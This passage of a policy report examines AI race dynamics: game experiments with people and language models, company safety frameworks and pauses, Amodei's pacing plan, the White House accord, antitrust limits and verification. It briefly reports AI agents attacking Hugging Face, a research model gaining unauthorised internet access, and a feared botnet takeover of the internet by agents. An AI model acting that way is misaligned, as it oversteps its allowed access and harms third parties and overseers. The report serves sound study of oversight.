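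Fernández Domingos and Han's main predictions were not supported, so they looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Players who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to play unsafe later.

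The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker, although the paper's title refers to this effect. After rounds in which both players had played safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe. This was just significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048, where *p* is now the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate was mostly in the opposite direction, with leaders slightly more likely to play unsafe again. A real effect of falling behind might be hidden here, because unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who take risks anyway.

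Exploratory findings like these are suggestions to test on new data, because researchers who look for patterns after seeing the results can find some by luck. With the usual threshold of 5%, someone who tests 20 unrelated patterns, none of them real, has a 64% chance of seeming to find at least one. The copying result would still be significant after a correction for 20 tests, since its *p*-values were 0.002 or lower in the main analysis, but the result for falling behind would not. The copying result also fits earlier experiments in which people often played something like tit for tat. But in the preregistered form of analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others overall, it narrowly missed the 5% threshold (*p* = 0.057).

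Even if players reliably made unsafe moves after their rivals did, this would not prove that the rival's move caused theirs, because each move depends on everything both players have done before. Pairing people with a program that moves at random would be a better test.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player race. In the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The share was 56% for people, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5.

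These averages hide different policies. The table gives the share of unsafe moves at each maximum risk for people, excluding the first round, and for five of the models.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
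| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it also played safe at the 60% level. If so, it followed the policy that earns a pair the most.

GPT-5.4-nano did not play as people did, although it looks the most human in the table. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each group's next move from five facts about the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the program's reliance on those facts when it predicted people's moves, and 7% when it predicted GPT-5.4-nano's. The predictions were only slightly better than chance for both groups, so neither percentage is precise.

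People also differed far more than copies of a model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, whereas every Claude Opus 5 player fitted one of two. A simulation that fills an industry with copies of one model will therefore probably show too little variation in how players race.

### Knowing the rules without following the game

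A model can choose a valid move without understanding the state of the race. Pham and colleagues tested this by putting 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always gave the right payoff for a single round. But it identified the current state of the race only 37% of the time, updated it correctly after a move 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Such a model may produce a plausible-looking race without weighing the prize against the risk.

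This is a warning about method more than a finding about current models. Claude Opus 5 is far more capable, and it probably could not have responded so sharply to risk without some grasp of the payoffs. But Pham and colleagues did not ask the seven models the full set of questions, so it is unknown how well the models understood the race.

Prompts can also outweigh the incentives. Pham and colleagues gave models six descriptions of a company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, measured attitude to risk had almost no effect on play. A described personality therefore works as an instruction and shouldn't be used to represent a real executive's temperament.

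Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger groups, with ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk. In groups of three, four and five, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of rivals increased, and the payoffs and prompts also changed with group size. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, extra teams usually increase the danger, but these results are too limited to test that.

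### Arms races and safety standards as single decisions

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more realistic stories. GPT-5.1 turned a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each built on a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister chooses between limiting autonomous weapons and accelerating their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. In others, an AI company decides whether to delay a release to finish its safety work, or whether to enforce strict safeguards even though a competitor might quietly loosen its own.

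Each model recommended an action for both sides separately. Across 15 models, the two recommendations together gave the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. Results for some of the models show how much this depended on the game:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
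| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved much as theory predicts, defecting where defecting was advantageous and cooperating where cooperation was an equilibrium. GPT-5.2 did the reverse. In these stories, a reliable promise that the other company will also delay might therefore be enough to get one model to delay but make little difference to another.

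The story mattered as much as the incentives. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models chose mutual defection in 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.5's cooperation rate in these games fell from 98% to zero. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because a story about autonomous weapons involves people who could die, and a model may care about them even though the two players' payoffs leave them out. But it means a model's play in abstract games is a poor guide to its advice about a real arms race.

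A model that cooperates with itself may do badly with other models. When Cobben and colleagues combined different models' recommendations, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 44 percentage points, because many of the other models defected.

The researchers then added a sentence or two to the prompts to represent cooperation mechanisms. The largest gain, 31 percentage points, came from saying that a respected mediator recommended the cooperative action. Unlike the mediators that Tewolde and colleagues tested, this one only gave advice, which leaves the incentive to defect unchanged. The gain therefore mainly shows that models follow recommendations.

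The prompts for contracts and messages backfired in the game of chicken, where the worst outcome is a crash, which happens when neither side swerves. Telling each side that the other had signed a contract to swerve raised the share of crashes from 6% to 38%, and a message promising to swerve raised it to 26%. Going straight is the best reply to a rival who is certain to swerve, but both sides were told the other would swerve, and neither was bound to do so. A contract that bound both companies to swerve would avoid this problem.

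An earlier abstract, *GT-HarmBench*, gives different figures (2,009 scenarios, 62% and gains of up to 18%), which the revised paper replaces.

### From £2 prizes to companies

In the human experiment, 100 points were worth £2, so a setback cost a winner little more than that. Players might have cared more about the difference between a 60% and a 90% risk if they had stood to lose a business. Companies also employ people to analyse such decisions, can talk to each other and sign agreements, and face regulators. The participants' indifference to risk is therefore the result least likely to carry over to companies. Their tendency to copy a rival is more likely to, because people reciprocate in many different games. But the participants were online workers reacting to a stranger's last move, so the result is only a reason to look for the same habit in companies.

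The design leaves out the danger that worries people most about AI, a disaster that harms everyone. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so falling behind protected players in a way it would not in such a disaster.

Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but every participant in their experiment had a rival. To test whether competition made people reckless, they would have needed a comparison group that developed the technology alone for similar rewards.

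Role-play can include more of what companies and governments do than an experiment that offers only two choices, so it can reveal moves that such an experiment excludes. *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game first developed in 2018, lets participants explore how AI might develop. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws its lessons from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. But the game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and the lessons depend on what three people noticed, so it is better for generating ideas than for measuring how often races turn dangerous.

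Experiments on prompted models provide little evidence about how executives behave, but they become directly relevant if executives ask models for advice. A model's advice on whether to delay a release could then depend on whether the executive mentions the people at risk or only the profits.

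## What AI developers have agreed and done

On 12 September 2026, leaders of four of the largest AI developers endorsed slower AI development, all within nine hours. All four companies signed a White House accord later that month, but it doesn't limit how fast any company develops AI. The companies' actions before and since show which kinds of restraint competitors can manage on their own.

### Promises that depend on rivals

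The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities they consider dangerous and the precautions they will take with models that have them. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

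One argument for conditional promises is that a company that keeps costly safeguards after its rivals have dropped theirs may lose customers without making the world much safer. Conditional strategies also sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If every developer followed OpenAI's clause, none would loosen its safeguards first. But if a developer without such a rule loosens its safeguards, the clause allows the others to loosen theirs too, though not as far.

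The weakness is that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Once one dangerous system is available, a second may seem to add little risk, but if several companies reason this way, together they could add a lot.

The law now covers some of the same issues. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit California's and the European Union's rules for advanced AI, but it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also has separate documents for the California law and its own policy. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that companies can formally comply with a reporting law while making their real decisions under other rules. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 clause may be changed or removed.

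### Companies that stopped by themselves

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed other development and stopped work on its next model for a time, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

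Anthropic has delayed a model too. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, in a post that Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.)

These pauses are the best evidence that a developer can slow down without an agreement. But they were short, and both of OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents. A company whose agents break into another company's systems risks lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws, so it has selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem. It has less reason to stop for a danger that everyone would share and that has not yet appeared. Anthropic's delay is closer to that case, but outsiders cannot tell when it would otherwise have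 started training.

### Amodei's three steps

Employees of AI companies had already called for a slower pace in a statement named "Pacing the Frontier", which ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* dates to the end of July. Employees cannot commit their employers, so the call carried more weight when Amodei (2026), a chief executive, took it up in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September.

Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. AI systems increasingly help build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and he thinks this has drastically sped up progress since the summer. The attack on Hugging Face also convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

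He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** Each leading company gives a team of outside experts lasting access like that of employees. The team checks that the company follows its safety practices, reports incidents, and assesses how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
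2. **Democratic coordination:** Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle.
3. **Global coordination:** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that the other side complies.

Pacing in this sense does not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators have since begun work there.

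*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the replies to Amodei. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote an hour later that Amodei was right. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed by early afternoon US Eastern time, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed work. Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators. He said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

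Such assurances help if developers are in a stag hunt, but change little if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, the call for a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. Anthropic's six-week delay partly meets that challenge, but is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants to gain.

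President Trump rejected a slowdown. He called warnings about AI "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called predictions of disaster irresponsible. Trump's opposition matters most for the second and third steps, which need government help.

### Can good practice spread without an agreement?

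Amodei uses the term "race to the top" for his theory of how one company's restraint can change its rivals. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

This mechanism relies on reputation, so it can work only for conduct outsiders can see. A recruit can easily learn whether a company admits evaluators, but not whether it is training its next model as fast as it can. OpenAI's promise to follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators fits the theory, although the companies also faced public alarm and the threat of new laws that week.

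Amodei acknowledges that the theory has a drawback. A company has more influence over the others when it leads, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks this is a bad tradeoff if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, especially since Amodei grants that a company in second place can also set an example.

In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation covering risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The first two go well beyond existing promises. According to Hot Air's summary, a company would have to assess risks before training a new leading model or using it internally, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

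### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary testing. An executive order in June asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and the final order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House would not publish its framework for these tests, so outsiders cannot judge what passing them means.

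On 29 September, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg began thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before the signing. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that he then drafted the text.

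Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

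Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The accord sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder, and the heads of the chip maker AMD and the software company Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. No Chinese developer is a party to the accord.

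On 3 December, the companies and a government task force agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since the White House statement quoted by CNA says the companies "will aim to" have them meet by that same day. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

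In January, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor. Hiring one would be only weak evidence of restraint, because a company may comply without changing what it does. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that some companies were already doing, or had promised, part of what the accord requires. It would be stronger evidence if an auditor found a fault and the company delayed a model because of it.

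### A standards body run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to launch it by early 2027. The idea comes from Hassabis, who proposed in July that the United States create a mostly industry-funded organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. The authority would set standards for those tests and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to reports summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

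The planned authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the industry. The planned authority would have no government oversight, and its founders have not said what it could do to a company that broke its rules. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration.

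Without compulsory membership, a developer that dislikes a standard can stay out or leave. The three founders include the companies that have shown the most interest in common standards, while a reckless developer has the least reason to join. Certifying auditors could still help by giving the accord's auditors a common standard and making it harder for a company to choose a lenient auditor.

On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of the most advanced AI. The next day, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Neither statement gives anyone the power to inspect or penalise a company.

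### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Competitors that agree to limit their progress may break US antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight explains that whether a court upheld such an agreement would depend on which of two tests it used.

Under antitrust law, some agreements, including price-fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, are illegal "per se", which means that courts do not consider their benefits. Courts judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. If a court decided that a pacing agreement was a bare restriction on output, a safety justification would be unlikely to make it legal.

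Safety arguments for limiting competition have failed before. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that an industry could not decide otherwise for itself.

The legal risk of an agreement between companies depends on what they agree to do. Investing together in safety research while each company sets its own timetable would be safer legally, but it would not solve the problem of companies racing each other. Amodei suggests limits on the computing power used in training, on the kinds of training runs, or on the use of AI to improve AI. Each of these limits restricts an ingredient of the product. Another option is a checkpoint, under which a model that could, for example, attack software by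 itself would need certain safety certificates before its developer went further. A court might see a checkpoint as closer to an ordinary safety standard, because it slows only models that have already become dangerous in this way. An existing law protects some joint research and production, but Holland & Knight considers that protection only partial.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement that could harm paying users (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press via Scripps News, 2026). To win, the subscribers would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because companies that each decide to slow down do not break the law merely by making the same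 decision. But even a weak case can lead lawyers to advise companies against discussing a slowdown with rivals.

Amodei wants the government to mediate between companies or waive the antitrust rules. The argument for a waiver is that the Sherman Act may forbid the kind of enforceable contract that could end a race.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that a few companies with similar commercial interests would write the rules for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver". A waiver for safety talks could also give them cover to discuss prices or customers. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

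A company needs no exemption to admit evaluators, delay a model or follow a published standard by its own decision. Companies also would not need one to obey a limit set by law, which would bind even developers that would never have signed an agreement. Amodei himself calls regulation of all leading American developers the most effective method of pacing. The case for an exemption is therefore strongest if Congress does not act and the companies' separate efforts turn out to be too small.

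### What someone would have to verify

Developers can rely on one another's promises only if someone can check them, and some promises are much easier to check than others:

| Promise | What an inspector must see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow stated safety practices | Training records, incident reports, internal discussions | Companies guard their trade secrets |
| Test models before release | The model and the test results | A company may already be using the model internally |
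| Limit computing power | Every data centre a developer uses, and what runs there | Better methods achieve more with the same power |
| Limit AI's role in building AI | How much of the research AI does, and how fast it improves the next model | No agreed measure exists |

Embedded evaluators could help with all four because they would work inside the company, with offices, access badges and company laptops, much as government supervisors work inside large banks. In theory, secrecy about internal models makes pacing harder to sustain, so evaluators would help most if their findings also reached rivals. Amodei's description of their job doesn't include this sharing. Detailed reports to competitors would raise antitrust problems of their own, but an evaluator could instead report only whether each company was within its limit.

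Companies have already fallen short of the plan. thezvi writes that letting evaluators in is useful, but that companies have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect intellectual property. An evaluator who sees only some projects can confirm that those follow the rules, but cannot rule out a faster project elsewhere in the company.

Another worry is whether evaluators are independent of the developers they evaluate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That income gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy. The magazine also objects to METR, the evaluator that investigated the July attack. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works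 at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties do not show that either evaluator has been lenient. Letting a regulator choose the evaluators and paying them from a common fund would reduce the conflict of interest.

In *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes it hard for even an honest evaluator to say whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution similarly thinks regulation will have less force without scientifically valid tests.

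Verification between countries is harder still. Amodei compares a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* replies that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions. The article cites the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them.

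This objection is persuasive against a speed limit that relies on observation from outside. Inspectors inside data centres could learn much more, but the United States and China would have to admit them to some of their most valuable facilities. Amodei accepts that agreements differ in difficulty and ranks four, from easiest to hardest:

1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
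2. testing before release, possibly through a global standards body;
3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement;
4. a substantial limit on the overall rate of progress, or even a pause.

### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

Critics on the left and the right suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep competitors out. The economist George Stigler argued half a century ago that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company worth over a trillion dollars can easily afford audits, evaluators and risk reports, but paying for them could ruin a new company. Rules written for companies that keep their models private might also make it impossible to publish models for anyone to use. Such open models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The American Conservative.

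The timing adds to the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he does not want the industry to police itself.

Whether pacing favours the leader depends on what it limits. If it holds every company to the same reduced speed, the leader stays ahead. If it sets a level of capability that nobody may pass until safety work catches up, the followers can close the gap while the leader waits, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. A law could exempt small developers by applying only to those that train the most capable models, but it would still protect the leading group from a newcomer about to join it.

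Amodei's other positions suggest that he is not simply trying to shield Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes letting companies escape liability for harm by showing that they complied with a safety law. Support from Musk and Hassabis, whose companies could be hurt by a rule that preserved Anthropic's lead, also suggests that the proposal does not benefit Anthropic alone. Their support does not answer Gomez's objection, however, because he, Musk and Hassabis all run or represent large developers that are based in the United States or owned by American companies.

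A company can want protection from competitors and still be correct that the technology is dangerous, so its motives don't show whether the policy is right. The practical response to suspicion about those motives is to keep companies from writing the rules or choosing the inspectors. Both the accord and the planned standards authority currently leave much of that work to the companies.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

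The other main objection is that American restraint would only let Chinese developers catch up. If China then built the most powerful systems with fewer precautions, the world would face the same danger and the United States would have less influence over it. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, or Chinese projects would pull ahead.

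The size of that lead is therefore crucial. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans' work. They save effort by training on the output of American models, copying methods that have already worked, and sometimes stealing secrets.

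On this view, China would slow down somewhat if the United States did. Suppose Chinese developers gain six months of progress by learning from American models, and American companies hold back each new model for six months longer. Chinese developers would then learn from each model six months later, so the gap between the two countries may hardly change. But delaying releases doesn't slow progress inside the American companies, so it doesn't reduce the dangers of using models internally.

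Limits on computing power would slow internal progress too, and they would shrink the lead more. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this put it one to two years ahead. If each doubling gains the same amount of time, American companies using only half of their computing power would lose about 30% of that advantage, or roughly 4 to 7 months. ChinaTalk also expects such limits to shrink the lead without eliminating it.

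These rough estimates allow for a delay of months rather than a pause of several years. They also depend on China staying short of advanced chips. Amodei wants to preserve that shortage through export controls while asking China to cooperate. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly.

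The New Indian Express argues that this is contradictory, drawing on a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Amodei seems to assume a situation in which the leading country pauses while the one behind sprints to overtake it. The model predicts that the follower will stop sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. Evidence of accidents might therefore slow China down more than export controls. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could carry such evidence without requiring either country to open its data centres.
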